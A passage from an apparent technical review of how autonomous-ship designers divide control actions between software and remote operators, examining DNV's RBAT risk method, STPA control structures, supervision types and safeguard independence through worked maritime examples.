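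TNO's breakdown includes a narrower function, "monitor automatic control", which van den Broek expects to become core work in remote centres. This function exists only because something else has already been automated, so including it in a breakdown reflects a decision about allocation. A designer who finds it there should ask what the person is monitoring and what they can do about it.

Maintenance consists largely of irregular manual work, such as finding faults and replacing parts, and DNV did not consider it a good candidate for automation. The analysis still has to cover it, because a ship that sails without engineers may need more backup equipment, better monitoring and a different maintenance schedule. DNV wrote that it had made inspection, maintenance and repair a top-level function, but its list of 26 top-level functions leaves them out, and they appear as a mission phase instead.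 TNO's breakdown includes maintenance during the voyage, in port and in the plan for the ship's life.

The stopping rule doesn't help much with maintenance. Designers can easily satisfy it by naming a service team in port as the one agent responsible for repairing a pump, but they still have to work out what the ship will do if the pump fails halfway through the voyage.

### Causes and dependencies

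The main objection to function trees, made in DNV's own report, is that they show what each function is for but are not suited to showing causes or how functions depend on one another. In the example, "adjust speed" and "adjust heading" are neighbours, but the tree does not show that both may need the same thrusters and electricity.

Van den Broek concludes that navigation cannot be divided into separate functions for perception and assessment, because what officers look for depends on what they already expect to find. This goes a little far, given that the same report divides navigation into dozens of smaller functions, but it is a good argument against treating those functions as independent. A designer who assigns vessel detection to one agent still has to find out what that agent needs from the others.

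RBAT accounts for dependencies partly through the column for other systems involved. Kvinnesland and colleagues also recommend including functional block diagrams in the ConOps. These show control actions as connected boxes where the actions depend on each other, including any outside the ship. The diagrams are helpful but optional, and can show only the connections the designers know about.

RBAT analyses one function at a time and assumes that related functions are working. For example, analysts who examine the navigation system's commands assume that the thrusters will respond. The more finely functions are divided, the more the assessment relies on such assumptions. Kvinnesland and colleagues therefore require a separate analysis of functions that must run continuously to keep the ship safe. This analysis should catch a power failure that stops several functions at once, but it is less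 likely to catch two systems that interfere with each other while working as designed.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method designed to include such cases. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards to prevent. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of controllers and the processes they control, with control actions going down and feedback going up. Next they look for control actions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. Finally, they look for what might cause those unsafe actions.

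A control structure is difficult to draw for a ship that nobody has built, so Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020), in *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure of an autonomous ship*, asked people who do the work now. They brought together two captains, a chief mate, a deck officer and an engineer, and went through parts of the open-sea navigation function with them. For each part, they asked what information the officers needed, where it came from, what the officers did in response, and what else might influence their actions.

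In the resulting structure, the navigation system controls a dynamic positioning system, which controls steering and propulsion. This puts steering below navigation, as DNV had considered doing. The seafarers' answers also led Chaal and colleagues to add signal lights and a system for avoiding grounding, both missing from their earlier version.

The officers said that they check the risk of collision with any object they detect, and change course if necessary, before they know what it is. Chaal and colleagues therefore sent data about detected objects straight to the collision avoidance system. A tree that listed detection, identification and collision avoidance as separate entries would not show whether the ship had to identify an object before changing course. The structure also shows that the lookout system must receive information about visibility, because poor visibility changes how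 it should use its cameras and radar.

The evidence behind the structure is thin. It comes from five people and covers only the open sea. Chaal and colleagues had not validated the structure, and they left some connections unsettled, including those with the engine and stability systems.

A more basic problem with using the control structure for allocation is that almost every box in it already has an agent, because Chaal and colleagues assume that a software controller takes over each function from a human one. They also start from how officers work today, which the neutral description of functions was meant to avoid. The seafarers said, for example, that they rely mainly on the electronic chart near the coast and more on radar farther out. That may be good advice for software, or it may only reflect what one person on a bridge can look at. It therefore makes sense to use a function tree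 to decide who does what, and a control structure to check whether the chosen agents will get the information they need in time.

A control structure can also extend above the ship. In a second diagram, Chaal and colleagues placed the remote centre under all of the flag state, the port state and the coastal state, because it was not yet clear which administration would provide remote operation and monitoring. DNV's hierarchy begins with the ship's mission, so it has no level where this question would arise.

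## Control actions: acquiring information, analysing, deciding and acting

Even a function at the lowest level of DNV's hierarchy, such as collision avoidance, can require more than one agent. Software may monitor the traffic and control the thrusters while a person ashore decides when to turn. To record this division, designers need a unit smaller than the function, and DNV uses the control action.

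### What counts as a control action

The term "control actions" comes from IEC 61839, which doesn't define it separately. IEC defines a control function as "control actions performed by humans or machines" to accomplish a functional goal, "including the associated information acquisition and processing". It defines tasks as the control actions that people perform to accomplish such a goal, without mentioning information. On the most natural reading, the control action is the intervention, such as opening a valve, and reading the gauge beforehand only accompanies it. Taken strictly, these definitions imply that someone who only reads the gauge has no task. IEC almost certainly didn't mean this, because its English text counts monitoring among the ways people carry out functions.

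In 2025, Kvinnesland and colleagues defined a control action as "acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of physical actions" within a control function. The "or" means that any one of these is enough, so reading a gauge is now a control action, and so is working out what the reading means. A control function is made up of these actions and is the control that people or software exert to accomplish a function. DNV's 2020 glossary still followed IEC closely, but its examples already listed detecting and calculating as control actions, so the 2025 definition matches how DNV was already using the term.

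RBAT allows only one performing agent for each control action, so if collision avoidance were a single action, a designer would have to give all of it to the operator or all of it to the software. Dividing it into four kinds of action lets the designer give the watching and steering to software and the choice of manoeuvre to the operator, while still naming one responsible agent for each action. This split by stage is independent of the split between adjusting speed and adjusting heading, and a ship may need both.

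Kvinnesland and colleagues also changed the IEC's definition of "task", in which a task serves one functional goal. They let a task draw on several functions and give it the same goals as an operation. During a harbour approach, for instance, an operator's task of watching the traffic may involve navigation, communication and manoeuvring at once. To see what a person's job involves, a reader therefore has to collect all the actions in the table of functions that are labelled as that person's.

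### The four stages

DNV took the four kinds of action from psychology. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. According to EMSA's 2020 report, the framework begins with four steps in human thinking: sensory processing, perception and working memory, decision making, and response selection. The corresponding machine functions are, in order, information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation.

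The last pair, selecting a response and implementing an action, match only loosely, because selecting a response is a mental step while implementing an action has a physical effect, such as moving a rudder. Designers need to be able to tell failures of selection from failures of implementation, since an officer can select the right turn and a helmsman can then put the wheel over the wrong way.

DNV wrote its own definitions for ships in 2020. Information acquisition is sensing and registering the data that a function needs, and may include organising and prioritising the data. Information analysis is interpreting the data to work out which actions are necessary. DNV lists four forms of analysis. Threshold analysis compares a value with a preset limit, such as the highest safe temperature for a bearing. Trending tracks how the value has developed, and prediction combines that history with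 what is likely to come next. Integration turns several variables into one, as when a radar uses another ship's distance, bearing and movement to calculate how close it will pass.

Decision-making means generating options, comparing them and selecting one. Action implementation means carrying out the decision. DNV places weighing conflicting goals in the decision stage, but expects the analysis to describe the situation with regard to each goal. For example, the analysis might show that holding course will bring two ships dangerously close and that a turn will make the cargo late. Deciding how much delay to accept for more distance between the ships is a separate action, and the designer may want a different agent to do it.

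DNV sorts its list of verbs by stage to keep descriptions consistent. The 2025 list has eleven verbs for acquiring information, thirteen for analysing it, six for deciding and about eighty for acting. Some verbs are in odd places. "Organize" and "prioritize" are listed under analysis, although the 2020 definition puts organising and prioritising under acquisition. "Calculate" is listed under analysis and "compute" under acting. The verbs for acting also include "monitor" and "inspect", although both mostly involve gathering information, and "approve", which most people would call a decision. "Adjust", the verb in DNV's main example ("adjust speed"), isn't on the list.

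This does little harm if designers use the list as a source of wording, which is how Kvinnesland and colleagues present it. But a software tool or a hurried reviewer could put actions in the wrong stage by sorting them by verb alone.

### How the class societies draw the lines

In 2020, DNV reviewed the guidelines of other classification societies and found similar stages in most of them. The table includes Bureau Veritas (the French society), ClassNK (the Japanese society) and an earlier DNV study for EMSA. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020) applied the stages to three uncrewed cargo ships sailing between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn.

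| Version | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNV guideline, 2018 | Detection | Analysis | Planning | Action |
| Bureau Veritas, 2019 | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision and action selection | Action implementation |
| ABS, 2020 | Monitoring | Analysis | Decision | Action |
| ClassNK, 2020 | Situation awareness | (same stage) | Decision | Action |
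| Øie and colleagues, 2020 | Detection | Analysis | Action planning and control | (same stage) |

The DNV, Bureau Veritas and ABS versions differ enough, despite their similarity, that a designer who moved from one to another would have to reclassify some of the work. DNV's 2018 guideline defines planning as determining which control parameters have to change to keep a function within its limits. This definition suits a thruster or a ballast pump, but it awkwardly describes an officer who considers several ways round a fishing fleet and then decides to change nothing. DNV's later definition, which includes options and trade-offs, fits that case better.

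According to EMSA's report, Bureau Veritas does not define its stages, so designers have only the names to work from. ABS calls its version an operational decision loop and asks designers to write requirements for each part. ABS calls the first part "monitoring", but DNV lists that verb under the last part.

ClassNK's division of the stages is the most consequential. Its first stage is situation awareness, which the psychologist Mica Endsley, in a widely used definition, describes as perceiving what is around you, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. If ClassNK uses the term in this sense, the stage covers both acquiring and analysing information. A designer who wants radar to find other vessels and a person to judge what they are doing would then have to divide the stage again to record this.

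The same three parts appear in the Japan Ship Technology Research Association's *Risk analysis procedure for MASS*, a manual from the Japanese MEGURI2040 programme. It introduces them with "such as", which allows for a finer division. It calls all three "decision-making subtasks", so "decision" names both the whole and its middle part. It also uses "task" for the operations and work involved in running a ship, whoever does them. Someone comparing a Japanese document with a DNV one should check how each uses "decision" and "task" before concluding that the ships they describe differ.

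Øie and colleagues combined the last two stages, planning and control, into one. Under that scheme, software that works out how to avoid a collision also carries out the manoeuvre. The scheme has no obvious place for cases where a person chooses the turn and software executes it.

### A ship on the starboard bow

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is in open water when another ship appears 6 nautical miles away on its starboard bow. The distance between them is shrinking at 20 knots and the bearing stays the same, so they will collide in 18 minutes if neither does anything. Both ships are under power, so the international collision rules require the cargo ship, which has the other on its starboard side, to keep out of the way. Its owner wants any turn to begin while at least 3 nautical miles remain, which leaves 9 minutes. All these figures are invented.

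The table lists the control actions and two ways to divide them between the ship's software and a remote operator. Each action starts with a verb from DNV's list.

| Stage | Control action | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Detect the other ship on radar | Software | Software |
| Acquiring | Receive its identification signal | Software | Software |
| Analysing | Classify it as a ship under power | Software | Operator |
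| Analysing | Predict how close it will pass | Software | Software |
| Analysing | Identify which ship has to give way | Software | Operator |
| Deciding | Generate possible turns | Software | Software |
| Deciding | Select a turn | Operator | Software |
| Acting | Turn to starboard | Software | Software |
| Acting | Monitor the other ship until it is clear | Software | Software |

In arrangement A, the software gives the operator a finished picture of the traffic and a few possible turns, and the operator picks a turn. In arrangement B, the operator looks at the camera image and tells the software what kind of ship is approaching and which of the two ships has to give way, and the software does the rest. The kind of ship matters because the rules treat a vessel that is fishing or under sail differently from one under power. Øie and colleagues assumed something like arrangement B for difficult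 cases, with a system that alerts the operator when it can't classify an object with enough certainty.

A brochure could describe both arrangements as "autonomous collision avoidance with a human in the loop". If the software needs one minute in total and the operator four, the turn begins after 5 minutes in both, with about 4.3 miles left. But if the operator must spend the first 5 minutes on another ship, the turn begins after 10 minutes, with about 2.7 miles left, which is too late to meet the owner's rule.

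While it waits, the cargo ship in arrangement A lacks only a decision, so a designer could let the software take its best option when time runs short. In arrangement B, the ship also lacks a judgement of which ship has to give way. The software could treat every unidentified vessel as one to avoid, but the rules normally require the ship with the right of way to keep its course and speed, and an unexpected turn can cause the confusion it was meant to prevent.

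The records for arrangements A and B could differ more than the ships themselves do. Under RBAT, analysts who find it too detailed to list every action instead name the agent that makes the decision. That is the operator in arrangement A and the software in arrangement B. The operator spends four minutes on the encounter in both cases, but a reviewer who saw only the summary for arrangement B would not learn that the ship needs a person.

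Even this depends on where analysis ends and decision begins. Identifying which ship has to give way looks like interpretation, so the table puts it under analysis. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, describe using the collision rules as assessing the situation, deciding which rule applies and then acting. By this description, the operator in arrangement B also makes a decision, and RBAT's shortcut no longer gives a single answer. When a person and software share a function, it is safest for the designer to write out the actions in full and worry less about what the stage is called.

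### Where the stages run together

To allocate work by stage, designers must be able to separate the stages. EMSA's report warns that each stage depends on the one before and that an agent may have to go through them several times, and DNV never claimed that the stages were independent.

Functions that depend on each other can still be divided between people and automation. An operator can choose a turn using software predictions, provided they arrive in time and in a form that a person can use. But an early error can undermine every later step. In both arrangements above, the radar has to detect the other ship. If it fails, the software can't classify the ship or alert the operator, who may be looking at a different vessel. Øie and colleagues considered this one of the main new risks of supervising several uncrewed ships. They based this conclusion on a two-day workshop with industry experts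 and an analysis of possible causes, but had no data to estimate how often it would happen.

A harder problem is that modern equipment often combines steps that are separate in the model. Zhang and colleagues describe laser scanners that use neural networks to recognise objects, and software that combines and analyses several streams of sensor data as they arrive. Such a system may report "ship" without presenting a plain echo for a person to interpret. A designer can still give detection to the software and classification to the operator, as in arrangement B, but only if the equipment also gives the operator something to classify, such as the camera image.

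The boundary between analysis and decision can disappear as well. *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) discusses navigation software trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Some of these networks have a form of memory that lets them infer features of the surroundings that the sensors don't show directly, and they use these inferences to choose the ship's next move. They don't output a prediction for a person to consider unless the designers add a step for it. Researchers have had promising results with these networks in dense traffic under the collision rules.

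*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, still describes a chain that runs from perception and prediction through evaluating an encounter to deciding what to do and controlling the ship's motion. But the methods it covers include software that learns how to avoid other vessels from data or simulated encounters. A designer may have to deal with software that keeps these steps separate or software that combines them, and a supplier's diagram with four boxes doesn't prove that the software has four parts.

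RBAT can in principle accommodate software that merges analysis and decision. Because one agent performs both, users can leave them undivided and name that agent, but then they can't examine the two separately. Suppose the software turns the wrong way in the crossing encounter. It may have misjudged the other ship's course, or it may have judged the course correctly and chosen badly. A misjudged course might call for training on more realistic traffic, and a bad choice for a change in what the training rewards, but someone who sees only the turn can't tell which fault it was.

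Such software cannot currently support arrangement A either. The operator could accept or veto the turn it proposes, but would have no prediction of the other ship's path to judge it by. Zhang and colleagues point out that neural networks are a "black box" to remote operators, and to seafarers on other ships who have to guess what the vessel will do next. A designer could help the operator by adding a second program that displays the other ship's likely path, but the navigation software might not have relied on that path.

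The stages therefore describe the ship's tasks better than they describe how its software works, but they are still useful for testing. Even if the software is a single network, testers can hide the other ship from one of the sensors, make that ship behave unexpectedly, or block the obvious escape route. These tests correspond roughly to acquisition, analysis and decision. They show whether the software can handle a difficulty at each stage, but not whether a separate part of the software is responsible for that stage.

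### The order of the actions

The four stages don't always happen in sequence. EMSA's report tells users not to "shoehorn" their functions into this order if the work doesn't follow it, and gives one example with a sequence and one without.

DNV's example with a sequence is unloading containers, which it divides between a local operator and an imagined automatic cargo loading system. The steps have to happen in order, because a container must be released before it can be lifted. But DNV describes the job by its physical steps, so the sequence is a series of actions and does not run through the four stages. Each step also involves some looking and deciding, since the container has to be located and someone or something has to judge whether it is free to lift. DNV itself recommends that users describe these earlier stages as well as the final action, and this example shows how easily they are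 left out when the physical steps are so obvious.

Harbour manoeuvring is the example whose actions have no fixed order. These actions, from detecting vessels to generating possible routes, come from all the stages. The ship detects vessels and works on its route throughout the approach, and a new vessel can make an old route useless at any moment. DNV suggests that users go through the verbs for each stage and pick out the actions that automation will affect, without numbering them.

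In the crossing encounter, the four control actions happen in order only at first. Once the cargo ship begins to turn, its software has to keep measuring the distance to the other ship. If the other ship turns as well, the prediction is out of date and the chosen manoeuvre may be wrong. Acting can also be a way of getting information. An operator may call the other ship by radio, or slow down to gain time, and then analyse the result. The seafarers whom Chaal and colleagues interviewed also described changing course to avoid an object before they knew what it was.

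ABS's loop is a better picture than a row, but a single loop still suggests that every action repeats at the same rate. Steering software may correct the heading many times a minute while the operator reconsiders the route once every 15 minutes. To check whether an operator has enough time, designers need to know how often each action recurs and what triggers it, neither of which can be inferred from its stage.

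Citing work by Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, DNV warned that people may find ways around automation, or stop using it, if it dictates the order in which they work. For example, an interface could follow the four stages exactly by making an operator confirm the type of the other ship before showing any possible turns. An operator who had already seen that their own ship must turn might well click through the confirmation without looking.

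### What automating one stage does to the others

Automating one stage also changes other stages, so the allocation table does not show the full effect of the change. The operator in arrangement A has less work to do before choosing a turn than an officer on the bridge, but making the choice is also a different task.

Parasuraman and colleagues rejected this idea in the paper that introduced the stages. One reason they gave for choosing carefully what to automate was that automation affects people's work. An officer who has watched the other ship for ten minutes already has a sense, when deciding, of how steadily it is moving and whether it has responded to other ships. The operator in arrangement A gets a prediction and a list, and has to develop that sense in four minutes or choose without it.

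*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which thirty people worked through simulation trials with different amounts of automation, which sometimes failed. While the automation was working, automating the implementation of actions helped their performance most. When it failed, people who had been removed from implementation were worse at recovering, so taking away this last stage had evidently affected how well they could do the others.

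When automation selected the option, however, people had a lower workload and better awareness of the situation, although performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options together than when either did so alone. The model places generating and selecting options in the same decision stage, but automation affected them differently, which is a good reason to list them as two actions, as in the crossing example. A simulation with thirty people provides limited evidence about remote operators, who may supervise ships for years and become good or bad at it in ways that a trial can't show.

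Research on pilots supports this point. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites earlier work showing that people can't simply "forget" a fully automated task, and that it helps them to keep some awareness of each part of the work even when a machine does all of it. It also warns against turning someone from an active controller into a passive monitor while society still holds that person responsible for the outcome. On an uncrewed ship, an operator who only selects turns may still need to see the radar picture the software used, a need that the table leaves out unless the designer adds a row for it, because the table assigns detection and prediction to the software.

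Øie and colleagues found the same difficulty in their hazard analysis. An operator who has to take over when analysis or planning fails may have little time and little knowledge of what happened before. If detection or classification fails, the operator depends largely on the same sensor data as the software. Giving the action to a person then helps only if the person can recognise something the software missed, such as the shape of a small boat in a camera image.

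A rule in DNV's 2018 guideline has the same weakness. For each element of a function, such as detection, the combined abilities of people and machines should be at least as good as on a conventional ship. An owner therefore can't use fast decisions to excuse poor detection. But an owner could meet the rule at every stage, with radar that detects ships better than a lookout, more accurate predictions, an experienced officer to choose the turn, and thrusters that respond at once. The ship could still avoid collisions less reliably than a conventional one, because the officer first sees the situation when the software prompts them to choose.

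## Performing and supervising agents, and what happens when one fails

DNV treats performing and supervising as separate roles. An officer who chooses a turn when the software prompts for one is performing part of the task, while an officer who watches the software choose is supervising in case it chooses badly. RBAT is largely a method for finding out what protects the ship when the performing agent fails.

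### Holding a control action

The performing agent of a control action is the one person or software system responsible for carrying it out, and is said to hold that action. This responsibility is practical, meaning that the action fails if the agent fails, and it is separate from legal responsibility.

In DNV's 2020 framework for EMSA, an agent could perform, support or supervise an action. The "support" role didn't distinguish help the ship needed from help it could manage without. Kvinnesland and colleagues instead use columns for other systems and other people, and list only those the action requires. An engineer who might offer good advice about the thrusters, for example, would not be listed beside "adjust speed".

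Analysts consider operator failure as a cause only if the performing agent is a person, although they count mistakes in setting up or maintaining the software as system failures. An agent that performs an action cannot also supervise it.

Because of these consequences, naming only the deciding agent is riskier than it looks when analysts don't want to split an action further. In arrangement B of the crossing encounter, the operator identifies the other ship and the software selects the turn, so analysts would name only the software. Nothing would then prompt them to ask what happens if the operator mistakes a fishing boat for a cargo ship. The owner could also list the operator as the supervisor who will catch a bad turn, even though someone who has misread the situation is less likely to notice that the turn is wrong. The general rules on independence should prevent this, but only if a reviewer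 notices the operator in the column for other people involved.

### Four kinds of supervision

A supervisory agent has an explicit duty to detect unsafe performance and act on it. Kvinnesland and colleagues distinguish four arrangements. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of supervision | What it requires | Example for a ship slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Active human | A person watches the function for as long as it runs and steps in on their own judgement | An operator follows the speed and the distance to the quay all the way in |
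| Passive human | A person stays close enough to step in when the system asks | An operator does other work until an alarm sounds |
| Software | A separate system watches continuously and steps in without a person | A separate controller cuts the thrust if the ship is too fast near the quay |
| None | Nobody and nothing watches | The ship slows down, or it doesn't |

In passive human supervision, software detects the problem and a person decides what to do. This suits problems that leave some time, because the person first has to work out what happened before the alarm. An active supervisor should already know, so active supervision has to be included in job descriptions, procedures and routines as well as in the risk assessment. Whether people can keep watching for hours is an empirical question.

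In EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), DNV still gave each control action one kind of supervision. "None" applied to the uncrewed cargo ship after it lost its link to shore. But the trials showed that who notices a failure can depend on its cause. For instance, an officer on board might watch an operation closely while an alarm about one of the systems involved goes to the remote centre. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that DNV therefore moved supervision to a later part of the method, and users now name a supervisor for each safeguard. This is more accurate, but "none" now rarely applies, because something has to trigger a safeguard before it can help.

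### What independence requires

A supervisor is useless if it fails together with the agent it supervises. Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest looking for four kinds of shared weakness. The two systems may share components, such as a controller that runs both programs. They may be exposed to the same fire, flood or radio jamming. They may both depend on a third system, such as power management. They may also have been built to similar requirements. For example, two satellite positioning receivers from different makers could fail in the same way when they receive the same unexpected signal.

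Errors shared by a controller and its backup are the hardest weakness to remove. A second copy of a controller protects against a broken component but not against a programming error, because both copies contain it. Writing the program twice, or running it on different kinds of hardware, helps against coding errors but not against a mistake in the specification. To guard against that mistake, designers need a different way of solving the same problem, such as checking satellite positions against an inertial system that tracks the ship's own movements.

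How complex the supervisor has to be depends on the function. An emergency shutdown system can be simple because it measures the process directly, without relying on the controller. If the pressure in a tank passes a limit, the system shuts the process down, whatever the cause. A similar limit might work for speed near a quay. But no single limit separates a good route through traffic from a bad one, so a software supervisor that could catch every serious navigation error might have to be as advanced as the navigation system and work on different principles. Such a supervisor would be expensive, which helps explain why owners turn to a person in the remote centre.

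The supervisor must also be able to detect a failure that the performing agent doesn't report. An alarm from the performing agent doesn't count as independent detection. Another system can check the data it receives, compare figures from several sources, or observe what the ship is doing. A thruster controller can reject a command that arrives late or out of range, but it will carry out a wrong command that arrives on time and within range.

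The rules are less clear when the performing agent is a person. Kvinnesland and colleagues state that no safeguard may depend on the agent that performed the failed action, but their more detailed guidance bars only software performing agents from taking part in safeguards and allows human ones. This is partly reasonable, because an operator who is steering towards a shoal can turn away when a grounding alarm sounds, whereas faulty software may repeat its mistake. But if the operator decides how to respond to the alarm, the operator is by definition the passive supervisor of their own steering. It would be clearer to record the alarm as the supervisor and the operator as the agent that carries out the correction.

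### A ship that does not slow down

Analysts test an allocation by supposing that the performing agent has failed and asking what would happen. In the worked example by Kvinnesland and colleagues, the propulsion and motion control system is supposed to adjust the speed of a ship in harbour. The guideword is "not provided", and the unsafe condition is that the ship fails to slow down. The cause could be a broken component, a programming error, or a combination of systems that nobody had thought through.

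An accident also requires something to hit, which Kvinnesland and colleagues call an enabling condition. In the example, it is a structure on shore. Exposure is low if the condition is present for less than 1% of the average operating time in that phase of the voyage, medium from 1% to 10%, and high above 10%. For intermittent events, exposure is low if they occur at most once in a hundred missions, medium if at most once in ten, and high if more often. DNV adapted these bands from ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles.

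The cargo ship's crossing from Horten to Moss in Norway takes about 35 minutes. If the whole crossing counts as one phase, a hazard present for less than 21 seconds has low exposure, and one present for more than three and a half minutes has high exposure. In the harbour example, exposure to the quay is high. Exposure measures how much of the time the surroundings are dangerous, not how often the propulsion system fails.

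Next, analysts describe the worst credible outcome if nothing intervenes. In the example, the ship hits the dock, causing one serious injury or several lesser ones, minor damage and less than a day's delay. This counts as "significant" for safety, the middle of five grades. The two higher grades are "severe", for one death or several serious injuries, and "catastrophic", for more than one death.

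The example also lists a speed limit of 5 knots, and the method allows such restrictions to lower the severity. This is reasonable if the ship has already slowed to 5 knots when the fault appears. But the failed function is the one that slows the ship down, so if it fails while the ship is arriving at its normal 10 knots, the limit has no effect. The example itself describes an impact at transit speed. Analysts who want to rely on the limit should therefore treat failure before and after slowing down as two scenarios.

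A speed limit protects against some hazards more than others. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect a collision with another ship below 5 knots to cause injuries but no deaths, while a collision with a small boat could still kill several people. Radar may also miss a kayak, which removes some of the warnings. The risk to kayakers can therefore remain higher than the risk to other ships, even if the ship meets kayaks much less often.

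### Counting the safeguards

The first protection is what RBAT calls fault detection, isolation and recovery, which the performing agent carries out itself, for example by switching to a duplicate controller. This works well for broken components, but the error that causes the failure can also disable the recovery. For instance, a program stuck in a loop may take up the processor time that fault detection needs. RBAT therefore gives built-in recovery only moderate credit.

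Analysts then look for independent safeguards, which the method calls mitigation measures. Each one that qualifies raises the effectiveness rating by one level.

| Independent safeguards | Rating with built-in recovery | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | Low |
| One | Medium | Moderate |
| Two | High | Medium |
| Three | Very high | High |
| Four | Extremely high | Very high |

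A safeguard qualifies only if it suits the failure, is available, survives the failure and is independent of it. If it needs a person, that person must be able to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. Each safeguard must also work against the original failure, so a second one can't rely on the first having slowed the ship a little before failing.

Kvinnesland and colleagues take the speed example only as far as the severity of the outcome, but their rules give a fairly clear idea of the rest. The navigation system might detect that the ship isn't slowing and command it to hold its position, but that command goes to the propulsion system, which has failed. In the example, the propulsion system receives its commands "from ANS or fallback systems" (ANS is the autonomous navigation system). The joystick in the remote centre therefore helps if the navigation system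 sends bad commands, but perhaps not if the propulsion system fails to carry out good ones. An emergency shutdown of the thrusters might still work, but it removes the thrust without stopping the ship, and at 5 knots a ship covers about 150 metres in a minute. With a quay ahead, analysts might have to leave the rating at moderate.

The owner could improve this by giving the joystick its own path to the thrusters. Analysts would find the problem only by checking where the joystick's commands go. That is a good reason to insist on the optional block diagrams.

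Analysts then look up the risk level from the severity and the effectiveness, using a separate matrix for each exposure band. The owner must reduce a high risk whatever the cost and a medium risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A low risk needs no further work.

### Fallback states

Some safeguards return the ship to normal operation, while others put it in a fallback state, designed for when it can't stay within the conditions it was built for. DNV used to call this a minimum risk condition. In this state, a ship can hold its position, drift with its thrusters idle, anchor or wait for a tow. Manual control from shore doesn't necessarily count as a fallback state, because the ship may be continuing its voyage with reduced capability.

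These states have very different requirements. Holding position needs thrusters, power and usually a position signal. Anchoring needs suitable water, and the route to Moss is about 200 metres deep in places. Drifting with idle thrusters needs almost nothing. Kvinnesland and colleagues treat it as a temporary state in which the operator has to act within a short time, but no operator can act if the link to shore has failed.

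An owner can arrange such states in a chain, in which the ship first tries to avoid the danger, then tries to hold position, and then waits for the operator to use a joystick, control the thrusters individually or shut them down. A long chain is useful when everyone knows the ship is out of control, but it adds little when the ship is responding normally and heading for a rock that nobody has noticed, because nobody will know to use it.

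### Why one operator counts only once

The same reasoning limits how much credit an owner can take for an operator. The operator may make the decisions for several safeguards, but each safeguard must have its own means of detecting the problem, so that a single missed warning doesn't defeat them all.

Suppose the ship that doesn't slow down has a joystick and individual thruster levers, each with its own path to the thrusters. If the operator would use either of them only after an alarm from the navigation system, they count as one safeguard, because without the alarm the operator would use neither. If the operator is also watching the camera and would notice the approaching quay without an alarm, there are two ways to detect the failure and two ways to respond, and the ship's owner can argue for two safeguards.

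This also explains why passive supervision often lowers the rating by one level, from high to medium in the example. Passive supervisors wait for an alarm, so the ship loses the safeguard of an operator noticing something unprompted. The loss is usually one level because the operator's own observation can count only once in any scenario, however many screens there are. If nothing else can detect the failure, that observation may have been the ship's only safeguard.

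Kvinnesland and colleagues apply the rule to a ship that sets off without a valid voyage plan and could run aground. They list three safeguards. First, the navigation system can take evasive action or hold position when the collision and grounding avoidance system warns it. Second, the operator can do the same after seeing the danger on camera, radar or the electronic chart. Third, the electronic chart can sound a grounding alarm, and if the operator doesn't respond in time, the navigation system holds position automatically.

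Only two of the three safeguards are counted, because the chart alarm and the grounding avoidance system may depend on the same position or chart data. With built-in recovery, effectiveness is rated high and risk medium. The result seems fair, but it depends on what the operator looks at. The camera is independent of the chart, but an operator who mostly watches the electronic chart would share its errors, making the second safeguard weaker than the rating suggests.

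### Two ships in difficulty

All of this assumes the operator is free. Analysts apply RBAT to one ship at a time, so Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest checking afterwards what happens when a fleet needs more attention than the centre's operators can give. In their example, two operators each actively supervise at least two ships. If one ship needs an operator's full attention, the safeguards that depended on that operator watching the other ships no longer qualify, and the analysts have to rate those ships again.

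Sometimes the conflict is predictable. If one operator supervises two ships and must watch each closely whenever it enters or leaves port, the ships can't enter or leave at the same time. The owner can avoid the conflict by staggering the timetable or by designing the ships to need only passive supervision in every phase.

Staggering works as long as both ships keep to the timetable. Passive supervision lets one operator watch two ships but not help both at once, because an operator steering one by joystick can't properly answer an alarm from the other. The owner may also have given up one level of effectiveness on every voyage to get this flexibility.

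Problems on sister ships are also correlated. Identical ships run identical software, and Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that duplicate controllers tend to react to unexpected input in the same way. Two ferries in the same fog bank, or on the same failing mobile network, may therefore need help at the same time. EMSA describes a concept in which two operators are on duty for ten ferries, so a third ferry in trouble would have to manage without an operator's help. In that description, the control room has screens for "all three vessels", a phrase that also appears in the cargo ship concept, so even a careful ConOps can leave it unclear how many ships an operator can see at once.

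For a fleet like this, analysts should rate at least one scenario in which the operator doesn't take over. If the ferry can reach a fallback state by itself and stay there until someone is free, the main consequence is delay. If it can't, the number of ships per operator is a safety limit, and the owner shouldn't be able to raise it without a new assessment.

### What the trials found

DNV first tried RBAT on its three fictional ships in three half-day workshops with five of its own staff. They went through functions one by one in the workshops and finished the rest at their desks. They had listed beforehand that the tool should be able to distinguish active from passive supervision, find critical functions and prompt discussion of the design, cope with different levels of detail, and tell risks apart instead of marking them all unacceptable.

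They found some large differences. On the small passenger ferry, they assumed the navigation system produced plausible but wrong output, so no alarm sounded. The operator was supervising passively and had no reason to look. Only the built-in recovery was left, which gave moderate effectiveness and high risk. On the cargo ship, they assumed a component failed and the ship stopped detecting other vessels. An operator was watching, and they counted intervention from shore, holding position and dropping anchor as three safeguards. Effectiveness was very high and risk was medium, although several people could have died in either case.

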